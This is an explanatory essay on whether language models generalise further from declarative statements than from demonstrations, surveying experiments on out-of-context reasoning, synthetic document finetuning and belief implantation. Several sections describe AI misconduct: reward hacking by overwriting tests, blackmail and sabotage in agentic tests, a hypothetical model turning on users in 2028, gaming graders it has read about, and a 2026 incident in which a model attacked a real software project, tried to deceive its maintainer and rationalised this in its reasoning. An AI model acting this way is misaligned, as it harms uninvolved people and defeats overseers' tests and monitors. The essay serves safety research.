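# Whether language models generalise further from declarative statements than from similar training examples, and how to test it

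## Statements, demonstrations and four meanings of "generalises more"

A language model is a program that learns to predict text. Its developers can teach it a behaviour by giving it examples, such as a thousand questions with answers in German. They can also give it text about the behaviour, such as an article reporting that a certain assistant answers in German. Either kind of training can change what the model does in situations the training text never covered, an effect called generalisation. Researchers don't yet know which kind generalises more, and the answer depends a good deal on what "more" means. It may also depend on the stage of training at which the text is used.

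### How developers train a language model

Pretraining is the first stage and by far the largest. The model learns to predict each next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge general corpus of web pages, papers, books and code by adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its output. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, compares the result to a sophisticated autocomplete in its plain-language *Notice On Model Training* (2024). *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), which documents every stage of training a fully open family of models, reports pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens. Pretraining produces a base model, which can continue almost any text but has not yet been trained to act as an assistant.

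Midtraining is further training on documents, after pretraining and before the assistant stage. *OctoThinker* (2025) traces the term's first reported use to an OpenAI job description from mid-2024. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that the term has no standard definition, and uses it for any intermediate phase with more specialised data, usually shorter than pretraining and longer than the training that follows. Ettinger and colleagues used 100 billion tokens, chosen mainly to strengthen code, mathematics and general knowledge. They also deliberately included instruction data and thinking traces (written-out reasoning), so their midtraining data already contained examples of an assistant at work.

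Alignment researchers, who study how to make models behave as intended, also use midtraining, but with much less data. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) describes an experiment with 230,000 documents about the conduct of AI systems, which contain about 340 million tokens, roughly a three-hundredth of the Olmo 3 midtraining. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes a very similar procedure at Anthropic, although the name differs. In synthetic document finetuning, researchers train a base model on machine-written articles, reports or stories that treat a chosen claim as true.

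In supervised finetuning, developers train the model on prompts paired with the responses they want, and it learns to produce similar responses. The dataset is tiny compared with the pretraining corpus. "Finetuning" can mean any later training on a smaller, chosen dataset, including documents, but without a qualifier it means training on chat examples like these.

In reinforcement learning, the model generates several responses, a grader scores them, and training makes responses like the high-scoring ones more likely, so there is no need for a model response to copy. The grader may be a human reviewer, as in Anthropic's notice, or an automatic check on whether a sum is right or a program passes its tests. *Reinforcement Mid-Training* (2025) names supervised finetuning and reinforcement learning as the two main methods of post-training, the usual term for everything that turns a base model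 into a product. Ettinger and colleagues add a step between them, preference tuning, in which the model learns from pairs of better and worse responses. For their 32-billion-parameter model, pretraining, midtraining and an extension to longer texts took about 47 days, and post-training took about nine.

### In-context learning and out-of-context reasoning

A trained model can also pick up information from its context window without further training, which is called in-context learning. The context window is the input the model processes when it answers, including the user's prompt and what the model has written so far. If the prompt contains an instruction to answer in German, or three sample answers in German, the model will usually answer in German without any change to its parameters.

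The prompt does not repeat statements from the training data at test time, so the model must rely on what training left in its parameters. When it does so without writing out the steps, researchers call this out-of-context reasoning. Evans (2026), in *Out-of-Context Reasoning in LLMs*, gives the example of asking who won the Nobel Prize for literature in Taylor Swift's birth year, with an instruction to answer at once. A model that replies "Camilo José Cela" has presumably joined two facts without writing either down. If it first writes "1989" and then looks for that year's laureate, it has reasoned in context. Shaki, La Malfa and colleagues, in *Out-of-Context Reasoning in Large Language Models*, use a simpler case, in which *a* < *b* and *b* < *c* appear only in training and the test asks about *a* and *c*.

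It is unclear whether the joining happens while the model computes its answer or earlier, during training. Evans also concedes that researchers often cannot be sure a model reasoned at all, since it may have memorised the answer; the best they can do is pick questions that are very unlikely to occur in the training data.

With a trained behaviour, the model has to infer how to act. *Taken out of context* (Berglund, Stickland and colleagues, 2023) describes this as going from declarative information to procedural knowledge, and tests it with invented chatbots for which the model was given only descriptions of their habits.

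### The London weather in 2050

*Tell, Don't Show* (Meinke and Evans, 2023) illustrates the contrast with a model asked to write BBC weather reports for London in 2050. The training data contain many BBC reports from 2023, and the model could reproduce their statistics, with the same average temperature and the same spread. But the data also contain scientific papers on climate change, which include statements that global temperatures will rise by 1°C by 2050. None of those papers resembles a weather report. A model that used those statements would keep the wording and layout of the 2023 reports and raise the temperatures.

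In this example, the old reports are demonstrations, which are training examples that show the behaviour itself, usually as a prompt with the wanted response. The sentences about warming are declarative statements, which are training text that sets out what is true, or what a model does or should do, without showing the behaviour. Meinke and Evans, who call statements "descriptions", went on to build small finetuning tasks in which the two kinds of data conflict.

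Whether a text is a statement or a demonstration depends on the behaviour being tested, not on its grammar. A 2023 report of rain and 14 degrees makes an assertion about London, but it counts as a demonstration here because the behaviour under study is writing weather reports. If the test were a quiz on the climate of the 2020s, the same report would be a statement. Some disagreements about how to label a dataset probably arise because experimenters haven't specified the behaviour they are testing.

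Statements about a model's own behaviour can be framed in several ways. Kutasov and colleagues tried documents on what Anthropic wants Claude to be like, what Claude tends to be like in practice, and what Claude prefers to do, which are three different claims about one trait. The best-known source of such statements is a developer's written account of how its model should behave and why, called a model spec or a constitution. *Claude's Constitution*, by Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, includes a statement asking Claude to behave consistently whether or not it thinks it is being tested. A transcript of Claude working honestly in an apparent test would be a demonstration of the same trait. According to its preface, the constitution "plays a crucial role" in training, so its statements are more than a public description of the product.

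### Format is a separate matter from content

Most experiments on this question put statements into documents and demonstrations into chats, so they change both the content and the format at once. The table shows four kinds of content in both formats, using the invented example of an assistant that asks for confirmation before it deletes anything.

| Content | As a document | As a chat |
|---|---|---|
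| Declarative statement | A manual that describes the assistant as always asking before deletion | A user asks how the assistant handles deletion, and it answers that it always asks first |
| Demonstration | A tutorial that reprints a session in which the assistant asks before clearing a folder | A user wants a folder cleared, and the assistant asks for confirmation |
| Explained demonstration | The same reprinted session, with the assistant adding that nobody can recover the files afterwards | The same request and the same question, with that reason in the response |
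| Story that shows a character act | A short story about an AI that stops before wiping a disk, with its thoughts narrated | A user asks for a story, and the assistant writes that one |

The columns differ in format (documents or chats), and the rows differ in content (statements or demonstrations). An experiment that compares the manual with the ordinary chat request changes both, so if the manual does better, the experimenter cannot tell from that result alone whether the content or the format was responsible.

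Kutasov and colleagues tested the effect of format by having Claude turn each of their documents about Claude's constitution into a chat, in which a user asks a suitable question and the assistant replies with the information from the document. The content stayed nearly the same, but models trained on the documents did better on tests of factual recall than models trained on the chats. The gap was less clear on open-ended questions. Format therefore has some effect of its own, at least on what a model can report about its constitution, so a fair test of statements has to hold format fixed or vary it deliberately.

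The lower rows of the table are harder to classify because they mix statements with demonstrations. An explained demonstration shows the behaviour and also states the reason for it. If it does better than a bare demonstration, the reason is a good candidate for the cause, but statements on their own remain untested. Stories are even harder to classify. Kutasov and colleagues used fiction because narration can give a character's motives along with its acts. The documents in OpenAI's experiment, which range from mock news features to film plot summaries, likewise show an AI choosing an action and give its reasons for rejecting the alternative. Both sets are documents in format, but their content is closer to demonstrations than a manual's is, so a reader who classes them as statements because they are not chats will misread the results.

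### Four questions in one phrase

To measure how far a behaviour carries, researchers need at least two tests. A near test resembles the finetuning demonstrations. A far test differs from them in task, format or stakes. For the assistant that asks before deletion, a near test might consist of more requests to clear folders, and a far test might put the model in charge of a company's backups, with no user watching. With such tests in hand, "statements generalise more than demonstrations" could be an answer to any of these questions:

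1. Do statements have any effect on behaviour?
2. Do they prevail when they conflict with demonstrations?
3. Do they give a higher score on the far test for the same budget?
4. Do they lose less of their effect between the near test and the far test?

The weakest of the four claims is that the statements have any effect at all. Testing it requires only a control, a second model with the same training minus the statements. The claim can be true even if the effect is far too small to matter to anyone who uses the model.

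A conflict test needs training data in which the statements and the demonstrations imply different behaviour, as in the weather example. It measures their relative strength, but not what statements would do where no demonstration opposes them, which is the more common situation for a developer who writes both.

The far score at a fixed budget is closest to what a developer wants to know, but "budget" could mean tokens, number of examples, or the cost of producing them. Kutasov and colleagues found that 3 million tokens of one chat dataset improved the average score on three agentic misalignment evaluations as much as about 85 million tokens of another. These evaluations are fictional scenarios in which a model acting as an agent has the chance to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. The smaller dataset was about 28 times as efficient per token, but that figure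 doesn't include the work of drafting and rewriting it over several rounds.

The last question is about fading, and its answer is a ratio rather than a score. Write *N* for the near score after training and *F* for the far score, with *N*₀ and *F*₀ for the baselines, meaning the scores of the control. Then

$$\text{share kept} = \frac{F - F_0}{N - N_0}$$

### A worked example

The following numbers are invented. Before any special training, the model that should ask before deletion does so in 40% of cases on both tests. The developer then trains one copy on demonstrations and another on statements, using the same number of tokens for each.

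| | Baseline | After demonstrations | After statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near test | 40% | 95% | 60% |
| Far test | 40% | 50% | 55% |
| Gain on near test | | 55 points | 20 points |
| Gain on far test | | 10 points | 15 points |
| Share kept | | 10 of 55 (18%) | 15 of 20 (75%) |

Statements clearly have an effect. They also give the higher far score, though only by 5 points, and keep a much larger share of their gain. But they do badly on the near test, so demonstrations are the better choice for a developer whose users mostly want folders cleared.

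If the statements reached 48% on the far test instead of 55%, they would keep 8 points of 20, or 40%, which is still more than twice the share for demonstrations. But the demonstrations would now have the better far score, at 50%. From these figures, one research group could report that statements generalise further and another could report the opposite, without either making an arithmetic mistake.

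The table doesn't show what happens when statements and demonstrations conflict, since both datasets teach the same behaviour. To test that, the developer would need to train two more copies of the model. Suppose the first learns only from demonstrations in which the assistant deletes files without asking, and it ends up asking in 5% of far cases. The second learns from the same demonstrations plus the original statements, and it asks in 15%. The statements have tripled the rate, but the second copy still follows the demonstrations in most far cases.

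The share kept can mislead even when the inputs are sound. It is meaningless when the near gain is small. For example, a dataset that added 2 points on the near test and 3 on the far test would have "kept" 150%. The share also depends on the scale. A score of 95% has almost no room to rise, so percentage points understate the demonstrations' effect on the near test. In log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of successes to failures, the demonstrations keep about 12% of their effect instead of 18%, while the statements stay at 75%. The 5-point lead on the far test could easily be chance with 100 test prompts for each model, because the standard error of that difference is about 7 points. With 1,000 prompts each, the standard error falls to a little over 2 points.

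A more basic problem with the ratio is that "near" means near to the demonstrations. A manual about deletion doesn't resemble a request to clear a folder or a job looking after backups. A model trained on the statements must already generalise across a change of format to score anything on the near test. Some of the statements' effect may therefore be lost before the near test, and a share of 75% can make them seem to generalise better than they do. OpenAI's experiment used tests at increasing distance from the documents themselves. It compared a model trained on documents about well-behaved AIs with one trained on documents about badly behaved AIs. The gap between the two was clear on multiple-choice questions that had served as seeds for the documents, smaller on questions from a textbook, and absent on most of the chat tests and on the agentic tests taken together.

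## Why the difference matters for deployed models

Before releasing a model, developers have to use a limited set of tests to predict how it will behave in situations the tests didn't cover. If demonstrations alone shaped its behaviour, developers could at least guess by reading them. But a pretraining corpus also contains statements about situations that no demonstration covers, including some statements about AI systems. Researchers worry about the effects of statements that nobody chose to include, and hope that statements written on purpose could guide the model where demonstrations are missing.

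### A model that is harmless until 2028

Meinke and Evans describe a hypothetical model whose pretraining data include documents from 2023 that predict advanced AIs will stage a coup in 2028 by threatening humans with annihilation. Its developers then finetune it on dated chats in which it always behaves well, such as helping one user with a tax return in 2022 and another with integrals in 2023. On 1 January 2028, a user asks for writing advice. The model might help, as it did in every earlier chat, or it might do what the documents predicted. In the paper's illustration of the second case, it demands the user's bank password and threatens to release a deadly virus. Both responses are consistent with the finetuning data, because none of those chats is dated after 2023.

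The general argument runs as follows:

1. Safety tests mostly resemble the finetuning demonstrations.
2. Deployment brings some situations that do not.
3. Pretraining data contain statements about those situations, including predictions of how AIs will act in them.
4. Statements can steer behaviour where demonstrations give no guidance.
5. Good test results therefore do not settle how the model will behave once deployed.

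The conclusion is modest, since it doesn't predict that any particular model will behave badly.

Anthropic's history gives some support to the claim about resemblance. Kutasov and colleagues report that nearly all of Claude 4's harmlessness training consisted of chats in which the model had no tools. That had been enough for models that people mostly chatted with, but it did not prevent blackmail in tests where Claude acted as an agent. Anthropic later trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios built like those tests, and its blackmail rate fell to nearly zero. In situations far from that training, though, Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training, so Sonnet's near-zero blackmail rate was a poor guide to the rest of its behaviour.

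Wider testing can find more problems, but it cannot establish that none remain. After its progress on the blackmail tests, Anthropic explored other simulated deployments and found agents that altered records or hid a code change. For the literal 2028 scenario, putting that date in a prompt would probably be enough, but the tester has to know that the date matters. Other conditions are hard to fake, such as a model being in a position to overpower the people who oversee it, which is the case Meinke and Evans have in mind. A capable model might notice small differences between a staged version and the real situation.

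Kutasov and colleagues suspect that models fall back on pretraining in situations their safety training covers poorly, and think the resulting expectations about how AIs behave come largely from science fiction. In one test of sabotage, they changed the name of the AI in the scenario, and Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more under other names than it did as "Claude". This fits the idea that safety training had attached good conduct to one character and left the others closer to their pretraining state. But science fiction, like other stories, is closer to demonstrations than to declarative statements. The result therefore supports a fallback to pretraining, but doesn't show that declarative statements cause the behaviour.

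The most doubtful premise is that statements steer behaviour enough to matter. In an experiment with a chat assistant, Meinke and Evans found that statements moved the probability of a response by a couple of percentage points at most, and they saw "currently no cause for concern". How much a small shift matters depends on how likely the response already was. If a statement doubles the odds of a response that demonstrations have made one in a million, the response stays extremely rare. If the demonstrations left it at one in five, doubling the odds makes it one in three. The probability of threatening a user who wants writing advice is presumably closer to one in a million. The 2028 scenario also requires a statement to bring out behaviour that no demonstration contained, whereas in the experiments statements only changed how often the model gave responses it had already been trained on.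 Meinke and Evans left the harder case to future work.

They also speculate that an attacker could exploit the effect. The attacker would plant statements that a trigger phrase is equivalent to inputs already associated with bad behaviour, instead of training the model to misbehave at that phrase.

### Tests that the model has read about

Berglund and colleagues point out a different way for safety tests to fail. Pretraining data includes papers, code and social media posts that explain how developers test language models. In their hypothetical example, a model learns from such text that some safety tests use an automatic grader, and that certain inputs can trick graders of this kind. During a test, the model recalls this and writes an answer that tricks the grader, although the prompt doesn't mention the trick and the model has never practised it. Its high score then reflects what it knows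 about the test, and the developers have no sign that anything went wrong.

This is a form of contamination, the problem of test questions leaking into training data. Developers can look for leaked questions by searching for matching text, but a paper that describes a test may share no wording with the questions, so the same search would miss it.

The argument requires the model to recognise the test, recall the right documents and apply them to itself. Berglund and colleagues illustrate the last step with Brad Pitt waking up with amnesia and reading in a newspaper that Brad Pitt needs daily medication. He won't look for the medicine until it occurs to him that he might be Brad Pitt. In the worst case, where a model behaves well in tests and plans to behave differently afterwards, it also needs an undesired goal and the ability to plan over a long period, neither of which Berglund and colleagues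 tested for. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) explains why ordinary training might not reveal such a goal. If a model has some other goal but knows it may be shut down for acting badly, it would behave throughout training just like a model that does its task as intended.

Since those papers appeared, developers have released reasoning models, which work through a problem in visible text before answering. If such a model recalled the coup prediction or a paper about safety tests, it might write that down, and a monitor could catch it. Both teams anticipated this objection and accept much of it. Meinke and Evans consider out-of-context reasoning more dangerous because any plan would exist only in the model's weights and activations. But monitoring depends on the model writing down what influences it, and a habit picked up in training can affect an answer without appearing in the reasoning.

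### The case for written principles

Kutasov and colleagues say that they "can't enumerate and train on every possible scenario" in which Claude could misbehave. A written principle is short and can apply to cases its author never thought of. If training on the principle makes a model act on it in those cases, the developer covers more situations than any collection of demonstrations could.

Askell and colleagues give an example in Claude's constitution. Partway through a task, Claude finds evidence that the business it is working for is running a massive financial fraud, and no specific guideline covers the situation. No set of demonstrations could cover every kind of fraud and evidence, so the constitution instead lists considerations that apply to all of them. Claude may be missing context, someone may have planted the evidence, and Claude could repeat a mistaken policy across many conversations.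 These are reasons for Claude to raise concerns or decline to continue rather than take dramatic action on its own.

Rules make behaviour easier to predict and violations easier to spot, and Anthropic's constitution keeps a few absolute prohibitions for that reason. For most other matters Anthropic prefers judgement, partly because it thinks that explained rules generalise better than unexplained ones. For example, a model trained always to recommend professional help when a user discusses emotional topics, even where this does the user no good, might learn that it is the kind of entity that cares more about covering itself than about the person it is talking to. Demonstrations without explanations carry the same risk, since a model trained in a narrow habit can also learn a broad lesson that nobody intended. Anthropic gives a similar reason for replacing its earlier constitution, a list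 of standalone principles, with one that explains them.

The constitution also contains statements that conflict with the pretraining corpus, such as that Claude is not the robotic AI of science fiction and that existing fears about AI need not apply to it. Kutasov and colleagues report that documents about the constitution, combined with suitable stories, reduced blackmail in their tests.

The hope that written principles will guide a model and the worry that harmful predictions will influence it therefore both depend on statements affecting behaviour in situations that demonstrations don't cover. Evidence that statements have little effect would make both less justified. But the effect needn't be equally strong in each case. Written principles have to work reliably to be much use as a safeguard, while a harmful prediction could do damage by influencing a small share of conversations. On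 the other hand, a developer can write thousands of versions of a principle and add demonstrations that agree with it, whereas a stray prediction about 2028 has to influence the model despite trillions of tokens about other things.

A model may learn a principle thoroughly and still not act on it. Kutasov and colleagues list this among the risks of their method, since a model could memorise the constitution and recite it perfectly without using it to guide its actions.

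### The 2026 UK AISI incident

In a security test in July 2026, a model's actions did not match what it said. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research organisation, asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that internet access was on and the usual cybersecurity safeguards were off. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the scope of the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the most severe case, it attacked a real software project and tried to deceive the maintainer, who had nothing to do with the exercise. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

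In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the episode in a simulation with no internet access. On long tasks, a model works from a summary of its earlier progress because its context window is limited. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the exercise. They then either let the model carry on or asked it directly about the situation.

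After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. Yet with all 16 additions, it continued the attack in all 25 runs (the researchers counted preparation as well as completed attacks). Forgetting can't explain this, since the facts were in the context window. When the researchers also added a section that explicitly told the model not to attack, it continued in only three of 25 runs. The specific prohibition mostly stopped the model, which the facts and whatever principles it had learned in training had failed to do. This is a problem for the case for written principles, because developers want them for situations in which nobody has thought to write a prohibition.

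Mythos 5 may have had a working principle against harming real people and misjudged whether it applied. The model often wrote that the maintainer was simulated, but its reasons were poor. For instance, it treated a file for an AI coding tool as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, although plenty of human programmers keep such files. The researchers found no clearly invalid reasons for thinking the maintainer was real. They call this one-sidedness a form of "motivated reasoning", probably aimed at finishing the task. Claude's constitution similarly warns about chains of plausible steps that lead to harmful acts.

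The result does not show that the warning failed. The constitution covers Anthropic's general-access models and does not fully fit some specialised ones, and Järviniemi and colleagues lacked detailed information about how Anthropic trained Mythos 5. They suggest that the model's alignment training may have carried over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks, but they could not check this or separate the effects of statements from those of demonstrations. The result is still a good reason for far tests to measure actions, because a model can answer questions about a principle correctly and still violate it.

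It also weakens the objection that monitors can read a model's reasoning. In the runs where models attacked, they reasoned explicitly about real-world harm in 11% to 57% of cases, depending on the model. In a separate incident, Anthropic's monitor would probably have missed Mythos 5's behaviour, because the model had justified it in its written reasoning. Still, the investigators relied heavily on that reasoning to work out what had happened.

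Mythos 5 was the worst case, but six of the seven models in the main comparison frequently attacked in situations where, if asked, they said that this would harm real people. This gap between what the models said and did depended somewhat on the wording of the question. When the question was only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in three models. In a broader set of 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 attempted the final stage of an attack in 60% of runs, compared with fewer than 1% for the later Claude Mythos 5.1 and none for Claude Opus 5.5. However, the newer models suspected that they were in an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore could not tell how much of the drop in attacks came from better alignment. Berglund and colleagues described a similar problem, although a model can also recognise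 a test from clues in the scenario, without having learned about it in training.

### An applicant with an unfamiliar profile

Statements in training data could also affect a model's ordinary decisions. Meinke and Evans describe a model that evaluates job applications and is given its first applicant with a particular demographic profile for a certain job. The model might judge the applicant based on similar profiles in its finetuning data or on general statements in its pretraining data. Most earlier research looked at generalisation from similar examples.

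Suppose a 58-year-old former nurse applies for a junior programming job at a company that uses a language model to assess applicants. The company has previously assessed several career changers in their thirties, nearly all of them favourably. The model's pretraining corpus contains many claims that older workers are slow to learn new software. The company could audit the model on its past applicants and miss any bias against her, because none of them was an older career changer. A model that relied on past cases wouldn't necessarily be fairer, since those cases may reflect old prejudices and some general statements in the corpus are arguments against age discrimination.

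A small effect is harder to dismiss here than in the coup scenario, because many hiring decisions are close. If the statements lowered the chance of an interview by two percentage points, about 2,000 fewer of every 100,000 such applications would lead to one.

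## Training on descriptions alone

The simplest way to test whether statements affect behaviour is to leave out demonstrations altogether. A researcher writes documents that describe what an assistant does, checks that none of them shows the assistant doing it, and trains a model on them, with a control for comparison. The researcher then measures three things:

1. Recall: can the model repeat the statement when a question is worded differently from the training text?
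2. Belief: does the model rely on the statement when a question touches on it only indirectly, and keep to it under challenge?
3. Behaviour: does the model act as described when it is put in the situation and nobody mentions the statement?

"Belief" is shorthand here. A model believes a claim, in this sense, if it consistently behaves as though the claim were true.

It helps to test whether a model recalls a description before testing whether it acts on it, because the two failures have different explanations. If a model can't recall that a certain chatbot answers in German, its failure to answer in German itself is a failure of memory. Fairly often, a model recalls the fact perfectly and still answers in English, which is a more interesting failure.

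### Seven invented chatbots

Berglund and colleagues ran this test in 2023, on models far weaker than current ones. They invented seven chatbots and gave each a habit. Pangolin answers in German, Albatross answers incorrectly, Raccoon gives an adjective's antonym, and Aardvark gives a country's international calling code. Kakapo extracts the name from the input, Narwhal gives the input's sentiment, and Quokka always replies that it is helpful, harmless and honest. Each test prompt named a chatbot and asked a question, which the model had to answer as that chatbot would. For example, when asked about the weather as Pangolin, the model had to reply in German, although the prompt didn't mention German.

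The researchers first trained the largest GPT-3 model on 300 copies of each description, for up to five passes, and tested it on 100 questions per chatbot. Its average accuracy was at most 6%, compared with 2% before training. They attributed the difference to noise in the automatic grading of one task.

The researchers then replaced the copies with 300 paraphrases of each description, written by ChatGPT, such as "Want German? Talk to Pangolin". Accuracy rose to 17%, and the model beat the baseline even when only a tenth of the data were paraphrases. The researchers also added demonstrations from three other chatbots, hoping the model would learn that descriptions predict behaviour, but this did not help without paraphrases. They left open why paraphrasing works. One plausible reason is that a model can predict a repeated sentence by memorising the exact string, whereas 300 different wordings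 have little in common except their meaning.

The 17% figure may understate how well the models absorbed the descriptions, because a model that doesn't know Zimbabwe's calling code will fail as Aardvark however well it has absorbed the description. Smaller models also did worse than larger ones with the description in the prompt, so the score in that condition is a better yardstick than 100%. But the test was easy in one respect, because GPT-3 could already write German and the description only had to bring out that skill. Berglund and colleagues suggest that tasks with no examples in pretraining would be a tougher test.

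Models learned to recall the descriptions much more easily than to act on them. With enough data, even the smallest models recalled the descriptions about as well as the largest, but they improved less at acting on them.

Accuracy also fell when the model had to combine two documents. In this version, the prompt referred to "Latent's AI assistant", some documents stated that the company Latent had released Pangolin, and others that Pangolin answers in German. The best model, a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA, scored 9%. With one prompt, however, GPT-3 answered most of the Pangolin questions in German, which is hard to explain unless it had connected the two facts.

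Another experiment tested whether a model can learn which sources to trust. Two invented news outlets, TechNews and BusinessNews, gave conflicting descriptions of each of 60 chatbots. For 40 of the chatbots, the training data also included descriptions without a source, which agreed with one of the outlets. The model then had to give the task of each of the other 20. When the unsourced descriptions always agreed with TechNews, the model gave the TechNews version in 98% of cases. The figure was 92% when they agreed with TechNews three times out of four, and 60% when they agreed with each outlet equally often. The experiment tested only recall, and early attempts to make the model act on the more reliable source's descriptions were inconclusive.

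### A reward that only one model found

The last experiment by Berglund and colleagues shows how a weak effect can become a strong one. They trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on the chatbot descriptions, but removed every description of Pangolin from the second copy's data. They then used reinforcement learning on both copies, with a prompt in English that involved Pangolin and asked for a film review. The reward for a review *y* was

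$$R(y) = \text{sentiment}(y) + 10 \cdot \text{is\_german}(y)$$

where the sentiment score runs from 0 to 1 and the second term is 1 for a review in German and 0 otherwise. Nothing in the prompt hinted at the large reward for German.

The copy that had read about Pangolin answered in German 88% of the time after 500 training steps, and its average reward reached 9.16. The other copy never learned to answer in German. It learned to write increasingly positive reviews, and its reward levelled off at 0.95, close to the maximum possible in English.

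Reinforcement learning can only strengthen responses that a model sometimes produces. The descriptions apparently made the first copy answer in German often enough to be rewarded, and the rewards then made German answers more common. So a statement that changes behaviour only occasionally may still have a large effect if later training rewards that behaviour. After the reinforcement learning, the first copy also tended to answer in German when the prompt named other chatbots, so the description no longer limited the habit to Pangolin.

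### Documents about reward hacking

In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues studied reward hacking, a behaviour that developers worry about. Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way that violates the intent of the task, for example by overwriting the tests meant to check a program.

The researchers used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write two collections of documents. In one, Claude is driven to maximise reward and often hacks. In the other, Claude tries to do what the user wants and never hacks. Both collections discuss reward hacking in general terms without demonstrating it. They use the relevant keywords about equally often, so a difference between the two resulting models is unlikely to come just from training on a lot of text about the topic. Comparing these two models therefore controls for exposure to the topic better than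 comparing either one with a model trained on neither collection.

After training base models on the documents, the team gave them tasks with a mild temptation to cheat, such as writing a persuasive review of a phone from its specifications. These are the results for the largest model in an internal series and for a separate Haiku model:

| | No extra documents | "Claude never hacks" | "Claude often hacks" |
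|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking, largest model | 4.7% | 3.5% | 9.1% |
| Reward hacking, Haiku | 4.1% | 2.9% | 7.2% |
| Reasoning about reward, largest model | 0.5% | 2.2% | 7.3% |
| Reasoning about reward, Haiku | 0.1% | 0.3% | 4.5% |

Training on the documents about a hacking Claude nearly doubled the rate of hacking, and training on the other documents cut it by a quarter or slightly more. Two smaller models in the series didn't fit the pattern. One did not hack more after training on the documents about a hacking Claude, and the team could not explain why. The other documents failed to reduce hacking in the second model, probably because it struggled to stay on task.

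Hu and colleagues also briefly trained the Haiku models with reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct formatting, then tested them on Python exercises whose grading code had a visible weakness. The model trained on documents about Claude reward hacking tried to overwrite the tests in 0.09% of cases, compared with 0.02% for the baseline. It succeeded in 0.03% of cases, and no other model succeeded. These rates are tiny, but the documents had made the model more likely to attempt a flagrant act that none of them showed. More realistic training afterwards removed this effect.

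Three features of the experiment limit what we can conclude from it. To get a clear signal, the team deliberately used a lot of text. The two collections contained roughly 150 million and 92 million tokens, and each model went through its collection three times. Some grading criteria were also vague, such as whether an answer used "overly complex or pretentious language". Finally, the models wrote in a scratchpad before answering, so they could have recalled the documents there and then reasoned from what they had written. Berglund and colleagues had not allowed their models to do this.

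### Writing documents that a model will believe

*Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) used false facts to study the middle step, belief. Its method builds on a document-writing pipeline that Wang and colleagues published earlier that year. It starts with a "universe context", several paragraphs describing a world in which the chosen fact is true, with background and consequences. A language model lists kinds of document that might mention the fact, such as news articles, textbooks and academic papers, proposes ideas for each kind, then writes, criticises and revises the documents. This usually produced 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, which cost around $80 per fact with a cheap model.

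The researchers mixed in an equal number of ordinary web pages and began each synthetic document with a short tag that the model saw but was not trained to predict. Without these two steps, the trained model tended to bring up the implanted fact when answering unrelated questions. For example, one model that had learned a false history of an ALS drug mentioned the drug when asked about careers in healthcare policy. Someone running an experiment on behaviour could easily mistake this habit for impressive generalisation.

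The researchers tested 24 false facts, mostly on Llama 3.3 70B, an instruction-tuned model. Some concerned events after the model's training data ended, so nothing in that data contradicted them. Others were false but conceivable recent events, subtle technical errors, or flagrant falsehoods such as gravity following an inverse cube law. One false fact was that cakes normally bake at 450°F (the usual temperature is 350°F). To see whether the model used this fact, the researchers asked it to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how long ovens last.

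They then told the model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from first principles. They also asked it to find the error in a text that assumed the false fact, and had a second model argue against the fact over four turns. Most implanted facts survived all three tests, except the flagrantly false ones. Longer reasoning made almost no difference. One reasoning trace included the common advice of 350°F, but the model still answered 450°F.

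Slocum and colleagues compared this training with putting the fact in the prompt. A carefully written prompt worked about as well on the indirect tasks, but the prompted model often abandoned the fact when challenged. Testing only whether the model used the fact would therefore have missed the main difference between the two methods.

The variety of the documents also mattered. The team kept the number of documents at 40,000 but varied how many different prompts they used to generate them. At one extreme, all the documents were paraphrases of the universe context. Models trained on these did about as well on direct questions as models trained on varied documents, but much worse on the indirect tasks. In the earlier finding, paraphrasing raised the GPT-3 model's score from zero to 17%, but paraphrases alone are probably a weak basis for testing how far models generalise from statements.

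For plausible facts, the implanted belief typically appeared after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or 1 to 5 million tokens, while implausible facts needed more. The best predictor of success was the probability the original model assigned to the false answer in a multiple-choice question. This is a reason to take a baseline measurement before training on statements about a model's own behaviour. A statement to which the model already assigns a high probability may be easy to implant, but there is also less for training to change.

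The original model also often agreed with the "false" facts about recent events, because the researchers had chosen surprising real events and denied that they happened. If they had not tested the original model, high agreement after training would have looked like success.

Belief also varied with the test used to measure it. The model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but could identify the law as false when asked to critique a text that stated it. Related beliefs do not always change together either. In *What happens when you train models on false facts*, a 3-billion-parameter model's beliefs shifted in the expected direction on related questions, but also shifted on control questions, where they should have stayed the same. An 8-billion-parameter model's beliefs mostly stayed the same on the control questions, but did not always change much on the related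 ones.

All of these beliefs were about the world. Slocum and colleagues note that their experiments did not cover normative beliefs, which are about what one ought to do. Many statements in a model's constitution are normative.

### The order of the words

A model sometimes learns a statement but can't use it in the way a test requires. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-3 on invented facts such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", but the model failed when asked who directed that work. When the facts put the name first, its accuracy was 50% on questions in the same order and 0% in reverse. When they put the description first, the figures were 96.7% and 0.1%. In the reverse direction, the correct name was no more probable than a random one. Training on thirty paraphrases of each fact did not help, because they all kept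 the original order.

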